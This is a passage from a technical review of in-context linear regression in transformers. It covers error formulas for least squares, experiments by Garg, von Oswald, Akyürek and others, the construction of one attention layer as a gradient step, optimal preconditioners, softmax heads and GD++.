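(σ²/n) · trace((XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀX) = σ²d/n.

The inputs cancel out. The result is exact for every X for which the inverse exists.

A fresh query does not cancel in this way. If the query and the examples come independently from the same normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, averaging over the query gives σ² · trace(Σ(XᵀX)⁻¹). Averaging over X as well replaces (XᵀX)⁻¹ with its mean, Σ⁻¹/(n − d − 1), so the error is

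σ²d/(n − d − 1), for n > d + 1.

*Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) proves the formula in these steps. The covariance matrix cancels, so stretching or correlating the inputs doesn't change the error. For d = 20, n = 40 and σ² = 1, the error is 0.5 at the given inputs and 1.05 at fresh ones. With 200 examples the two errors are nearly equal, at 0.10 and 0.11. With 22 examples they are 0.91 and 20. The error at fresh inputs is so large because a random X with barely more rows than columns often has very little data along some direction. Normal inputs are close to the most favourable case, since Mourtada shows that no distribution of inputs can bring the worst-case error below σ²d/(n − d + 1), which is 0.95 for 40 examples.

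Adding noise with variance 1 to the running example shows the same effect. The expected squared error is 1 at each of the two given inputs, in line with σ²d/n = 1. At the query (0, 1) it is 2, because least squares predicts y₂ − y₁ there and the noise variances of the two examples add.

The standard studies of in-context learning draw fresh inputs for each prompt. In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023), for instance, every prompt has its own weight vector, examples and query, and only the distribution of the inputs stays the same. These studies use fixed-design formulas by taking the X of one prompt as given, working out the best prediction for it, and then averaging over many prompts. The derivation of ridge regression above also took X as given, which is valid because w is drawn independently of the inputs.

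The problem would be much easier if X were fixed throughout training. If every prompt contained the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) and the query (0, 1), the least-squares answer would always be y₂ − y₁. A network could store the coefficients −1 and 1 in its parameters without learning to do regression. When each prompt has new inputs, the network has to compute the coefficients from the prompt.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery*, compared transformers with LISTA, an older family of solvers trained on problems that all share a single input matrix X. The task was to find a weight vector with 3 nonzero entries out of 20 from 10 examples. On the X used in training, the LISTA solvers did about as well as a small 12-layer transformer trained on varying inputs. On new matrices, they did worse than standard iterative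 methods that require no training. Retraining two of the solvers on many different matrices did not close the gap, whereas the transformers handled new matrices well.

Among transformer studies, *In-Context Learning with Representations* (2024) comes close to a fixed design. Each prompt labels the same first N entries of a fixed dictionary, and the model predicts the labels of all the entries, so only the labels change from prompt to prompt.

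### A transformer trained on linear functions

Garg and colleagues established the regression problem as a test of transformers. Their main model is in the same family as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, but is far smaller. It has 12 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and 9.5 million parameters. They trained it on functions of 20 inputs, with no noise and τ² = 1, for 500,000 steps of 64 prompts each. Training took about 7 hours on one graphics card.

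The researchers began training with easier problems, in which only 5 of the 20 input coordinates were nonzero and each prompt had 11 pairs. Every 2,000 steps they added one coordinate and two pairs, up to 20 coordinates and 41 pairs. This schedule often made training four times faster. Without it, the loss stayed flat for a long time before falling sharply, and in 50 dimensions it did not fall at all within the 500,000 steps. For the 20-dimensional problem, the schedule made little difference to the final accuracy.

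The researchers report the squared error divided by d, so that always predicting 0 gives an average error of 1. As the number of examples grew, the transformer's error fell in nearly the same way as that of least squares. With 20 examples, where least squares reaches exactly zero error, the transformer's error was 0.02, and with 40 it was 0.0006. Averaging the products y_i x_i and averaging the outputs of the nearest inputs both did far worse.

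They also kept the examples fixed and varied the query to see what function the model had inferred from the prompt. With at least 20 examples, the gradient of its predictions with respect to the query pointed almost exactly along w. With fewer, it pointed along the part of w that the examples determine, as the gradient of the minimum-norm least-squares fit does.

The transformer's error is too low for it to have simply stored the weight vectors from training and picked the right one. Garg and colleagues calculated the error in the best case for memorisation, where a model stores all 32 million training vectors and always chooses the one closest to the true w. That error would be about 0.2, because even 32 million random points are thinly spread in 20 dimensions. The transformer's error with 40 examples was below 0.001.

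A second experiment strengthens the argument. The researchers trained a model on only 10,000 distinct weight vectors, combined with fresh inputs each time. Predicting with the best stored vector would give an error of about 0.5, yet the model did almost as well as the original model. Training on 1,000 vectors still produced some in-context learning. When the researchers instead limited the number of complete prompts, a model trained on a million prompts came close to the original, and one trained on 100,000 was weaker but still useful.

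So this transformer learns a new w from its prompt rather than selecting one from memory. It has much less to learn about the form of the task, since every function in its training was linear.

### Prompts unlike the training prompts

If the model had learned a general method for regression, changing the input distribution should not make its predictions much worse. Garg and colleagues tested several such changes without training the model further.

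When the inputs all lay in a random 10-dimensional subspace, 10 examples were enough in principle to determine the output, and the model's error was 0.036 with 10 examples and 0.0014 with 20. The model could evidently handle inputs with redundant information, which almost never appeared in the training prompts. When the query was at right angles to all the example inputs, the examples gave no information about its output, and the model correctly predicted a value near 0. When the query repeated one of the examples, the error was 0.001 or less.

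In another test, each coordinate kept the same sign in all the examples but not in the query, so the query usually lay far from every example. The error was 0.062 at 20 examples and 0.004 at 40. These errors are three to seven times those on ordinary prompts, although Garg and colleagues describe the model as unaffected. A method based on finding similar inputs would have done much worse, so the results rule it out.

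When the outputs were noisy, the model's error roughly followed that of least squares, including a peak near 20 examples, where the random-design formula also predicts a steep rise. The best method for these prompts is ridge regression with λ = 1, which has no such peak. The model was trained only on noise-free data, for which least squares is optimal, and it continued to use something similar on noisy data.

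The model coped less well with inputs that varied much more in some directions than in others. Its error followed that of least squares up to 10 examples and then stopped falling. Changes of scale exposed a clearer weakness. The researchers multiplied either all the coefficients of w or all the inputs by a constant and measured the error at 40 examples, where the unscaled error is 0.0006:

| Factor | Error with rescaled weights | Error with rescaled inputs |
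|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.58 |

Least squares has an error of zero in every row. In the running example, tripling the inputs to (3, 0) and (3, 3) gives the outputs 6 and 3, and the formula still returns w = (2, −1). Shrinking the inputs to a third of their usual size was enough to make the transformer's answers useless. The outputs are then so small that always predicting 0 would give an error of about 0.11 on the same measure, well below the model's 0.30. Rescaling only the query did little damage over a wide range, so the problem is mainly in how the model processes the examples.

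Garg and colleagues compared models with 0.2, 1.2 and 9.5 million parameters on problems with 10 to 50 dimensions. Larger models were generally more accurate, and size usually helped most on prompts that differed from the training data. When the inputs were rescaled, however, size had no clear benefit, and results varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Later studies have found other distribution shifts under which such models fail but least squares does not.

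### Sparse functions, trees and small networks

Garg and colleagues also trained separate transformers on three other kinds of function, again with 20 inputs. They scaled the errors so that a model that always predicts 0 would have an error of 1.

The first kind was linear, but only 3 of the 20 coefficients were nonzero. A method that exploits this needs fewer examples. The standard one is the Lasso, which replaces the ridge penalty with one on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and so sets many coefficients to exactly zero. With 10 examples, the transformer's error was 0.09 and the Lasso's was 0.08, while least squares would leave an error of about 0.5. The Lasso has no closed-form solution and normally takes many iterations, but the transformer produced its answer in one pass through its 12 layers.

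The second kind was the decision tree, which here reached its output through four yes-or-no questions, each about the sign of an input. With 100 examples, the transformer had an error of 0.12, against 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many trees. When the researchers gave XGBoost only the signs of the inputs, its error fell to 0.31. The comparison favours the transformer because it had trained on trees of exactly this form, while XGBoost is a general-purpose method that starts from scratch on each prompt. Still, no efficient algorithm is known to be optimal for such trees, so the transformer may have found a useful one that nobody has described.

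The third kind of function was a small neural network with 100 hidden units and random weights. The transformer matched a network of the same design trained on the prompt's examples by a form of gradient descent. Both had an error of 0.17 with 100 examples. The researchers then tested the same transformer on linear functions, which had not been part of its training. Its error was 0.34 with 20 examples, 0.05 with 50 and 0.01 with 100. The small network, trained on the same kind of examples, had errors of 0.37, 0.04 and 0.003, while least squares needs only 20 examples to reach zero. The transformer could learn linear functions from its prompt, but it needed about as many examples as gradient descent on a small network, the method suited to its own training tasks.

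## One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

The transformer that Garg and colleagues trained on linear regression has 12 layers, too many to work through by hand. A single layer of linear attention is simple enough to work through, and von Oswald and colleagues showed that with the right parameters it carries out one step of gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, starts from some parameters and repeatedly moves them a short distance in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Here the step updates the coefficients w of a linear function fitted to the prompt, while the transformer's own parameters stay fixed.

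### The construction

The squared loss of a weight vector w on the n context examples is

L(w) = (1/2n) Σ_i (w·x_i − y_i)².

Its gradient, the vector of its slopes in each coordinate, is

∇L(w) = (1/n) Σ_i (w·x_i − y_i) x_i.

A step of size η moves w to w − η∇L(w). If the starting point is w = 0, every term w·x_i vanishes and the step arrives at

w₁ = (η/n) Σ_i y_i x_i.

The prediction for the query is therefore

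w₁·x_query = (η/n) Σ_i y_i (x_i·x_query).

Linear attention computes sums of just this kind, in which each example contributes a value multiplied by a dot product. To get this particular sum, von Oswald and colleagues put each example into a single token e_i = (x_i, y_i) and write the query as (x_query, 0), with 0 in place of the missing output. They then choose

W_K = W_Q = [I 0; 0 0], W_V = [0 0; 0 −1], P = η/n times the identity matrix,

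where I is the d × d identity matrix. The layer's computation for the query token then runs as follows.

1. The key and query matrices keep the inputs and erase the outputs, so k_i = (x_i, 0), q = (x_query, 0) and k_i·q = x_i·x_query.
2. The value matrix keeps only the output and flips its sign: v_i = (0, −y_i).
3. The sum over the examples, multiplied by P, is (0, −(η/n) Σ_i y_i (x_i·x_query)).
4. The residual connection adds this to (x_query, 0). The last entry is now minus the one-step prediction, and a final multiplication by −1 corrects the sign.

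The flipped sign is useful because the same update changes the last entry of each example token to y_i − w₁·x_i, the error left after the first step. A second layer could continue gradient descent from these errors.

The construction is not unique. The output depends on the weights only through the products PW_V and W_KᵀW_Q, and doubling one product while halving the other leaves it unchanged. The gradient step can also start from a nonzero vector w₀, if w₀ fills the lower left block of W_V and −w₀·x_query replaces the 0 in the query token.

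### Does training find it?

The construction proves only that a layer could work this way. To test whether training produces such a layer, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on noise-free tasks with 10 input coordinates and 10 examples per prompt. They drew the inputs uniformly between −1 and 1 and used new tasks at every training step. For comparison, they built a second layer by hand from the matrices above, using the best η they found on 10,000 tasks.

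On 10,000 further tasks, the trained and constructed layers had the same loss and almost identical predictions. The weight vectors implied by those predictions pointed in almost the same direction. After a single rescaling, the trained matrices matched the constructed ones, and a layer built from the average of the two sets of matrices had the same loss as either. Both layers also got worse in the same way on larger inputs, for which the step size was too big.

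This set-up made the layer's task easier because each token already contained an input together with its output. Garg and colleagues used separate tokens for the two. When von Oswald and colleagues did the same, they needed two attention layers, the first with softmax, and the trained model matched one step of gradient descent rather than two. During training, shortly before the model's loss fell, the first layer's output at each token became sensitive to the neighbouring token. They interpret this as the first layer copying information so that each input and its output share a token, which lets the second layer take the step, but they call the evidence preliminary.

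### One step on the running example

The running example has the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) with outputs 2 and 1, and the query (0, 1), whose true answer is −1. One step from zero gives

w₁ = (η/2) · [2·(1, 0) + 1·(1, 1)] = η · (1.5, 0.5),

and the prediction for the query is 0.5η. Every positive step size therefore predicts a positive number. A step size of −2 would happen to give −1, but it would also predict −3 for the first example, whose output is 2.

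The error comes from correlation between the two input coordinates. Without noise, y = Xw, so the step can also be written as w₁ = (η/n)XᵀXw, and in this example XᵀX = [2 1; 1 1]. The off-diagonal 1 mixes the coefficients. The second entry of w₁ is (η/2)(1·2 + 1·(−1)) = η/2, which is positive even though the true coefficient is −1, because the first coefficient outweighs it. The second example's output is the sum of the two true coefficients, but a single step uses the whole output to update both entries.

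If the inputs were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the outputs would be 2 and −1, XᵀX would be the identity matrix, and one step of size 2 would recover w exactly. Least squares undoes the mixing caused by correlated inputs by multiplying Xᵀy by (XᵀX)⁻¹, but a plain gradient step doesn't include this multiplication.

### The best that one layer can do

Other choices of the matrices might do better than a plain step. Three groups worked out the best possible choice in 2023. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, analysed noise-free tasks with normally distributed inputs of covariance Σ and weight vectors with independent standard normal entries. They proved that the lowest training loss a single linear attention layer can reach belongs to a layer that computes

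w₁ = A · (1/n) Σ_i y_i x_i, with A = ((1 + 1/n) Σ + (trace(Σ)/n) I)⁻¹.

The matrix A is a preconditioner, which rescales the gradient step by different amounts in different directions. A layer can apply it by replacing I with A in the product W_KᵀW_Q from the construction above. For long prompts, A is close to Σ⁻¹, which removes the correlations that the inputs have on average. The trace is the sum of the input variances, and the term containing it shortens the step when the prompt is short and the inputs vary a lot.

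Zhang, Frei and Bartlett independently derived the same optimum in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*. In *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, Mahankali and colleagues (2024) added noise to the outputs and showed that the training loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's implied weight vector and the ridge regression solution. Training therefore pushes the layer towards ridge regression, and a gradient step is as close as a single layer can get. When the inputs have independent standard normal coordinates, this step has no preconditioner.

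The size of the remaining error follows from a short calculation for that kind of input without noise. All directions are alike, so A reduces to one number a, and

w₁ = aSw, where S = XᵀX/n.

The squared error at a new query, averaged over queries, is ‖aSw − w‖². Averaging over w too, and dividing by the error of always predicting 0, gives

a² · mean(trace(S²))/d − 2a · mean(trace(S))/d + 1.

The mean of S is the identity matrix, so the middle term is −2a. S² is a sum over pairs of examples, (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_iᵀ x_j x_jᵀ. Each of the n(n − 1) pairs of different examples contributes I on average. Each of the n pairs of an example with itself contributes (d + 2)I, since the mean of ‖x‖² times the square of one coordinate is 3 from that coordinate and 1 from each of the other d − 1. Together they make (n + d + 1)/n times the identity, and the error is

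a²(n + d + 1)/n − 2a + 1.

This is smallest at a = n/(n + d + 1), where it equals (d + 1)/(n + d + 1). Ahn and colleagues' formula gives the same a when Σ is the identity.

For d = 20 and n = 40, a is 0.66, so the layer returns a weight vector that is on average a third too short. With a = 1 the length would be right on average, but the error would rise from 0.34 to 0.525 because the effect of random correlations in each prompt would not be scaled down. The next table compares the error of the single layer, trained separately for each prompt length, with the lowest possible error in 20 dimensions.

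| Number of examples | Best single layer | Least squares |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0 |

The 12-layer transformer of Garg and colleagues had an error of 0.0006 with 40 examples, over 500 times lower than that of the best single layer. A single layer would need about 35,000 examples to match it. A single layer also does poorly on the uniform inputs that von Oswald and colleagues used. With 10 examples in 10 dimensions, the best single step of gradient descent leaves about half the variance of the outputs unexplained, so their layer was a poor regression method even though it closely matched gradient descent.

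Noise adds one term to the formula, λ = σ²/τ², which is the optimal ridge penalty. The best a becomes n/(n + d + 1 + λ) and the error becomes (d + 1 + λ)/(n + d + 1 + λ), excluding the noise in the query's own output.

### If the inputs never changed

The whole gap between one layer and the best predictor comes from the fact that every prompt has new inputs. Suppose that all prompts shared one design matrix X, and only the weight vector, the noise and the query varied. Training could then settle on the preconditioner

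A = n(XᵀX + (σ²/τ²)I)⁻¹.

One step with this A gives

A · (1/n)Xᵀy = (XᵀX + (σ²/τ²)I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

which is the ridge regression solution with the optimal penalty. A single layer would be exactly Bayes-optimal, for any query. (Without noise and with fewer examples than dimensions, the inverse does not exist, and a pseudo-inverse, which gives the shortest fit, takes its place.)

In the running example, without noise, A = 2 · [1 −1; −1 2] = [2 −2; −2 4]. The average of the products y_i x_i is (1.5, 0.5), and multiplying it by A gives the true weight vector, (2, −1). The layer therefore correctly predicts −1 for the query. But the same A fails when the inputs change. With inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the same w, the average of the products is (1, −0.5). Multiplying it by A gives (3, −4), so the layer predicts −4 instead of −1.

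When the inputs vary between prompts, each prompt needs its own inverse, (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹. Mahankali and colleagues point out that a single layer cannot compute this inverse, because the layer's implied weight vector is at most quadratic in the inputs, while the inverse is a much more complicated function of them. Ahn and colleagues' matrix A is the best compromise across all the design matrices that a prompt might contain.

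The compromise adds less error in two situations. When prompts are long, XᵀX/n is nearly the same from prompt to prompt, so the problem approaches a fixed design and the error of one step goes to zero. When the noise is heavy, the penalty dominates XᵀX, so ridge regression comes close to a short gradient step. With λ = 10 in the running example, ridge regression gives about (0.24, 0.07), and its prediction for the query is also positive.

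### How training reaches the optimum

Training is not guaranteed to find the best parameters. The layer's prediction multiplies a number u, from the value and projection matrices, by a matrix U, from the key and query matrices, which makes the loss non-convex. For example, if u and U both start at zero, the gradient is also zero and training cannot start.

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved that the product uU still converges to the optimal A if the parameters start small and in a suitable form. They studied gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the average loss over infinitely many prompts. They showed that the squared gradient is always at least a fixed multiple of the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss, so training cannot stall before it reaches the minimum.

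The same analysis bounds the error for training prompts of n examples and test prompts of m examples. The error is at most of order 1/m + 1/n², ignoring factors that depend on the dimension d and the covariance. Some error remains even with an infinitely long test prompt, because the layer still shrinks its estimate by the factor it learned for n examples. For d = 20 and n = 40, this remaining error is (21/61)², or about 0.12.

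Mainali and Teixeira (2025), in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, solved the whole course of training for a related model. Its outputs are vectors, and each task stretches the inputs along the same axes as their covariance matrix, which lets the researchers treat each direction separately. If s is the variance of the inputs in one direction, the preconditioner's entry a for that direction follows the equation

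da/dt = (2/T) · a(1 − a/a*), with T proportional to 1/s²,

where a* is its final value. The solution is an S-shaped curve. Growth is slow while a is small, then fast, and it levels off near a*. A direction with twice the variance develops about four times as fast, so the layer learns the directions one after another, starting with the one in which the inputs vary most. The loss falls in steps, with a plateau whenever the faster directions have converged and the next has barely begun.

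Garg and colleagues also saw a long plateau followed by a sharp drop when they trained without starting on easier problems. Their inputs varied equally in all directions, so the order of the directions cannot explain this pattern, but the slow start of an S-shaped curve might. Mainali and Teixeira expect similar behaviour in nonlinear transformers, but they derived it only for the linear layer.

In practice, the number of training tasks is finite. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) simplifies the layer further, to a single parameter matrix, and includes the number of training tasks as a variable, along with the prompt length and the input dimension.

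### When the input covariance changes

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett showed that a trained single layer still works on many prompts unlike its training data. Tripling the true w triples the outputs and therefore the prediction, so the relative error stays the same. In a long prompt, noise in the outputs averages out, and the layer can predict accurately for queries from almost any distribution.

The layer does not cope with a change in how the inputs of the examples vary. After training on long prompts with covariance Σ, its preconditioner is close to Σ⁻¹. If the inputs of a long test prompt have covariance Σ′, the layer predicts approximately

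x_query · Σ⁻¹Σ′w

instead of x_query·w. Multiplying all inputs by c multiplies the covariance by c², so the prediction is c² times too large. Tripled inputs give predictions nine times the correct value, however many examples the prompt contains. Least squares is unaffected, because it computes the inverse from the inputs it is given.

Training on prompts with many different covariances does not solve the problem either, as Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved. They drew the variance of each input coordinate at random for every prompt and found that gradient flow still reaches the global minimum, but no single A suits all the covariances. When the variances follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and all prompts are very long, the best A divides every coordinate by 3, and the average prediction is a third of the true answer. The layer is right for coordinates with variance 3, predicts too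 little for those with smaller variance, and predicts too much for those with larger variance. Even with unlimited examples from each task, its error is a third of the error from always predicting 0.

The researchers also trained GPT-2-style transformers on both kinds of prompt, in 20 dimensions. These deeper models handled moderate changes in covariance much better than the single layer did, particularly after training on varied covariances, but they were still less accurate than least squares when the variances were nine times larger than in training. The proof of failure covers only a single linear attention layer, so it doesn't establish whether deeper models must also fail.

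### What softmax changes

Language models mostly use softmax attention, for which the algebra above is no longer exact. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained single softmax layers with different numbers of heads on noisy tasks with 5 input coordinates and 40 examples. In every head, training reduced the relevant parameters to two numbers, ω and μ, so that the head computes

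μ Σ_i y_i exp(ω x_i·x_query) / Σ_j exp(ω x_j·x_query).

This is μ times a weighted average of the outputs, with more weight on examples whose inputs point in the same direction as the query. Statisticians call such a method kernel regression, and it is all that a layer with one head does. Training a layer with two heads produced a positive head, with ω about 0.13 and μ about 3.5, and a negative head, in which ω and μ were both negative.

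Since ω is small, exp(ωs) is close to 1 + ωs. The two weighted averages then share almost everything except the terms in ω, and their difference is approximately

(2μω/n) Σ_i y_i (x_i − x̄)·x_query,

where x̄ is the average of the example inputs. Apart from the subtraction of x̄, this is one step of gradient descent. The step size 2μω is about 0.91, close to the 0.86 that the formula for noisy linear attention gives for this problem. Two heads had a lower error than one, and further heads brought no improvement. When the inputs were correlated, the heads learned a preconditioner.

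He and colleagues describe the result as optimal up to a constant factor, but that factor can be large. In their setting, the formula for one linear step gives an error of 0.14, leaving out the noise in the query's output, while ridge regression has an error below 0.015.

Softmax has a clear advantage in that its weights always add up to 1, so the layer adapts to prompts of any length. If a linear layer's parameters contain the factor η/n, with n fixed at the training length, doubling the prompt length doubles the step size unless something else corrects for it.

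*Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) proves that softmax attention behaves like linear attention when prompts are very long, and that the convergence proof of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett then carries over to it. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) similarly concludes that, as the prompt grows, the output of a single softmax head approaches the direction of one gradient step on the loss averaged over the whole data distribution. These results are consistent with the advantage of two heads in the experiments of He and colleagues, because those prompts had only 40 examples.

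Softmax matters more when the task is not linear. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) trained single layers to classify points on a sphere by the nearest of several hidden class vectors. Linear attention learned an ordinary gradient step. Softmax attention learned a step in which the similarity of two points depends on their distance. The size of that step depends on the prompt and shrinks when many examples lie near the query. Softmax attention performed better on the harder versions of the task, and they found that both the distance-based similarity and the variable step size contributed.

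Linear attention, by contrast, takes the linear step whatever the task. Mahankali and colleagues proved that this step remains the best choice for a single layer even if the training outputs come from a random neural network. According to *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* (2026), such a layer can learn only the linear part of a nonlinear function of w·x. For standard normal inputs, (w·x)² has no linear part because the products y_i x_i average to zero, so the layer learns nothing useful from any number of examples.

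### Feed-forward blocks and a better starting point

Von Oswald and colleagues showed that a feed-forward network (MLP) placed before linear attention can turn each input x into a list of features m(x). The attention layer then takes its gradient step on a linear function of these features, so the combination can fit curves. On sine waves, its predictions closely matched those of a neural network after one step of gradient descent on its last layer.

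An MLP also helps with linear tasks if the weight vectors are not centred on zero. In all the results so far, the average w across tasks is 0, which makes 0 the natural starting point for a gradient step. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024), in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block*, let the weight vectors vary around some other mean β*. They proved that a linear attention layer alone then has an unavoidable extra error that grows with the squared length of β*. Adding an MLP, even a linear one, removes this error, because the block can take its step from a learned vector β:

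w₁ = β − A · (1/n)Xᵀ(Xβ − y).

In the running example, a step of size 1 from β = (2, −2) leads to (2.5, −1.5). This moves the prediction for the query from −2 to −1.5, closer to the true value of −1. A step from zero always gives a prediction with the wrong sign.

The extra error can be large. With 20 dimensions, 40 examples, no noise, and coefficients that each have mean 10 and variance 1, the bound of Zhang, Wu and Bartlett implies that linear attention alone has an expected squared error of at least 32. A method that ignores the examples and always predicts β*·x_query has an error of only 20. The researchers also tested six-layer GPT-2 models in this setting, and the loss was 0.013 with MLPs and 8.871 without them. When the mean was zero, the losses were 0.003 and 0.024, respectively.

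Adding more attention heads does not solve this problem. Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent*, found that heads beyond d + 1 bring no further gain, and that an error remains when the mean is not zero. They instead replace the 0 in the query token's output slot with a trainable first guess, w₀·x_query. With the right w₀, a single linear attention layer again performs one step of gradient descent.

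Xie and colleagues also asked LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to rate how similar two sentences are, and found that adding an initial estimate to the prompt consistently lowered the squared error. They take this as a sign that the models use the estimate as a starting point for learning from the examples. But the estimate is also useful information, so a model could benefit from it without doing anything like a gradient step.

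## What deeper trained models compute

The 12-layer transformer of Garg and colleagues is far more accurate than the best single attention layer, so its later layers must add something beyond one gradient step. Several groups have tried to identify the algorithm it uses, drawing on four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What researchers do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Choose parameters by hand that make a network run the algorithm | Whether training finds such parameters |
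| Behaviour | Compare a trained network's outputs with the algorithm's | Whether another algorithm gives the same outputs |
| Probing | Train a second, small model to read one of the algorithm's quantities from the network's activations | Whether the network uses that quantity |
| Intervention | Change the quantity inside the network and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts | Whether the result holds for other networks and prompts |

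### From gradient steps to least squares

Akyürek and colleagues supplied the first three kinds. For their constructions, they showed that one transformer layer can move numbers from a token to a later one, multiply two matrices, divide by a number, or apply a linear map. A fixed number of these layers can take a gradient step on one example, using token vectors whose length grows in proportion to d.

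A second construction handles ridge regression, which needs the inverse of XᵀX + λI. The Sherman–Morrison formula updates a known inverse R when one more input x arrives:

R ← R − (Rx)(Rx)ᵀ / (1 + xᵀRx).

The denominator is a single number, so the update never inverts a matrix. In the running example with λ = 1, R starts as the identity matrix. The input (1, 0) changes it to [0.5 0; 0 1], and the input (1, 1) then changes it to [0.4 −0.2; −0.2 0.6]. Multiplying this last matrix by Xᵀy = (3, 1) gives the ridge solution, (1, 0).

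Each theorem covers one update, and further updates need more layers. Since each update starts from the result of the previous one, a 16-layer network could not work through 40 examples this way.

To study behaviour, the researchers trained transformers on tasks with 8 input coordinates and 40 examples. The best model had 16 layers. On noise-free prompts, the squared difference between its predictions and those of least squares was less than 0.01 per dimension for almost any number of examples. With fewer than 8 examples, it followed the fit with the shortest weight vector, as least squares does. Nearest-neighbour methods and a single gradient step matched its predictions much less closely. When the outputs were noisy, the closest match was ridge regression with the Bayes-optimal penalty σ²/τ², for every combination of noise and prior variance they tried.

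Even without noise, the algorithm that a model matched best depended on its depth. One-layer models came closest to a single step of gradient descent, although the match was poor. Models with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more layers came closest to least squares. Akyürek and colleagues describe these changes as a series of transitions between algorithms.

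A single iterative method that stops early in shallow networks could produce the same pattern. In the running example, six steps of gradient descent with η/n = 0.6 give the weight vector (1.76, −0.68), while ridge regression with λ = 0.1 gives (1.76, −0.69). A network that ran those six steps would look like ridge regression in any comparison of outputs.

The network's width had a similar effect to its depth. Token vectors of length 16 were enough for ridge-like predictions in 8 dimensions, and vectors of length 32 were enough in 16 dimensions. The inverse in the Sherman–Morrison construction has 64 entries in the first case and 256 in the second, so the trained models must use their space more compactly than the construction does.

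Akyürek and colleagues froze a model trained on 4-dimensional tasks and trained probes to recover two quantities from its activations. The vector Xᵀy became readable around layer 7 and the least-squares weight vector around layer 12. The probes failed on the input layer, so the network must have done some of the computation. The probes also recovered Xᵀy much less well from a control model trained with one fixed w, which could do its task without learning from the prompt.

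The order fits an algorithm that computes Xᵀy before w. But gradient descent and ridge regression both use Xᵀy and end with a weight vector, so finding these quantities does not show which method the network uses. A probe with a hidden layer also did better than a linear one, so the network stores the quantities in a nonlinear form, unlike the constructions. The probe itself may also do part of the computation.

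### Correcting the curvature

Von Oswald and colleagues asked whether a stack of linear attention layers performs one gradient step per layer. They first applied a single trained layer repeatedly. The loss soon diverged, as it did for repeated gradient steps of the same size. When they multiplied each update by 0.75, both methods lowered the loss steadily over 50 repetitions.

When they trained several layers together, the result was better than plain gradient descent with the same number of steps. The running example shows what there is to improve. The matrix XᵀX = [2 1; 1 1] stretches vectors by a factor of 2.618 along the direction (0.85, 0.53) and by only 0.382 along (0.53, −0.85). These factors are its eigenvalues. A gradient step

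w_{k+1} = w_k − (η/n)Xᵀ(Xw_k − y)

multiplies the remaining error along each direction by 1 − (η/n)s, where s is the eigenvalue. With η/n = 0.6, the factor is −0.571 in the first direction and 0.771 in the second, so the second is slow. Larger steps would speed it up, but once η/n exceeds 0.76 the error in the first direction grows. The difficulty depends on the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, called the condition number, which is 6.9 here.

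The trained stacks behaved like a variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++. Besides its gradient step, each layer changes every input, including the query:

x ← x − γXᵀXx.

A single attention head can do both if a few more entries in the matrices of the one-step construction are nonzero. The change replaces each eigenvalue s with s(1 − γs)². With γ = 0.2, the eigenvalues in the running example go from 2.618 and 0.382 to 0.594 and 0.326, and the condition number falls to 1.8. The correct answer to the query stays the same, because the outputs are still a linear function of the new inputs and the query is changed in the same way.

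The new example inputs are (0.6, −0.2) and (0.4, 0.6), and the new query is (−0.2, 0.8). The products y_i x_i now add up to (1.6, 0.2), so a first gradient step with η/n = 2 predicts 2 · (−0.32 + 0.16) = −0.32. This has the same sign as the true answer, −1, whereas a first step from zero with the original inputs always has the wrong sign. In the construction, each layer takes its gradient step on the inputs it receives, before transforming them, so the transformation first improves the gradient step in the next layer.

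GD++ with one tuned η and one tuned γ closely matched the predictions of a two-layer model that used the same parameters in both layers, even for inputs larger than those in training. Averaging the trained and constructed weights did not raise the loss either, which is stronger evidence that the model implements GD++ than matching predictions alone. For a five-layer model with separate parameters in each layer, GD++ with η and γ tuned for each step matched the predictions almost perfectly, but averaging the weights raised the loss. The deeper model may therefore arrange the computation differently.

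In the trained two-layer models, γ fell from 0.179 with 10 examples to 0.029 with 100. This fits the account, because XᵀX grows with the number of examples and a smaller γ is then enough.

The thesis *Context Collapse* shows that the best parameters for such a stack can be less familiar. It analyses two layers with shared parameters, applied to inputs with two coordinates. The optimal preconditioner only rescales the gradient along the coordinate axes when there are fewer than 15 examples, but also rotates it when there are 15 or more.

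Softmax attention matches gradient descent less exactly. Von Oswald and colleagues found that one softmax head could not reproduce a gradient step, but two heads came much closer. The unwanted entries in the two heads' key-query matrices had nearly opposite values and cancelled. This fits the pair of positive and negative heads that He and colleagues found in 2025. Both results concern a single layer, so they don't show what a stack of softmax layers computes.

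### Layers that converge like Newton's method

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that full transformers improve too fast from layer to layer to be running gradient descent. They compare them with iterative Newton, a method that builds up an estimate B of the inverse of XᵀX:

B₀ = αXᵀX,
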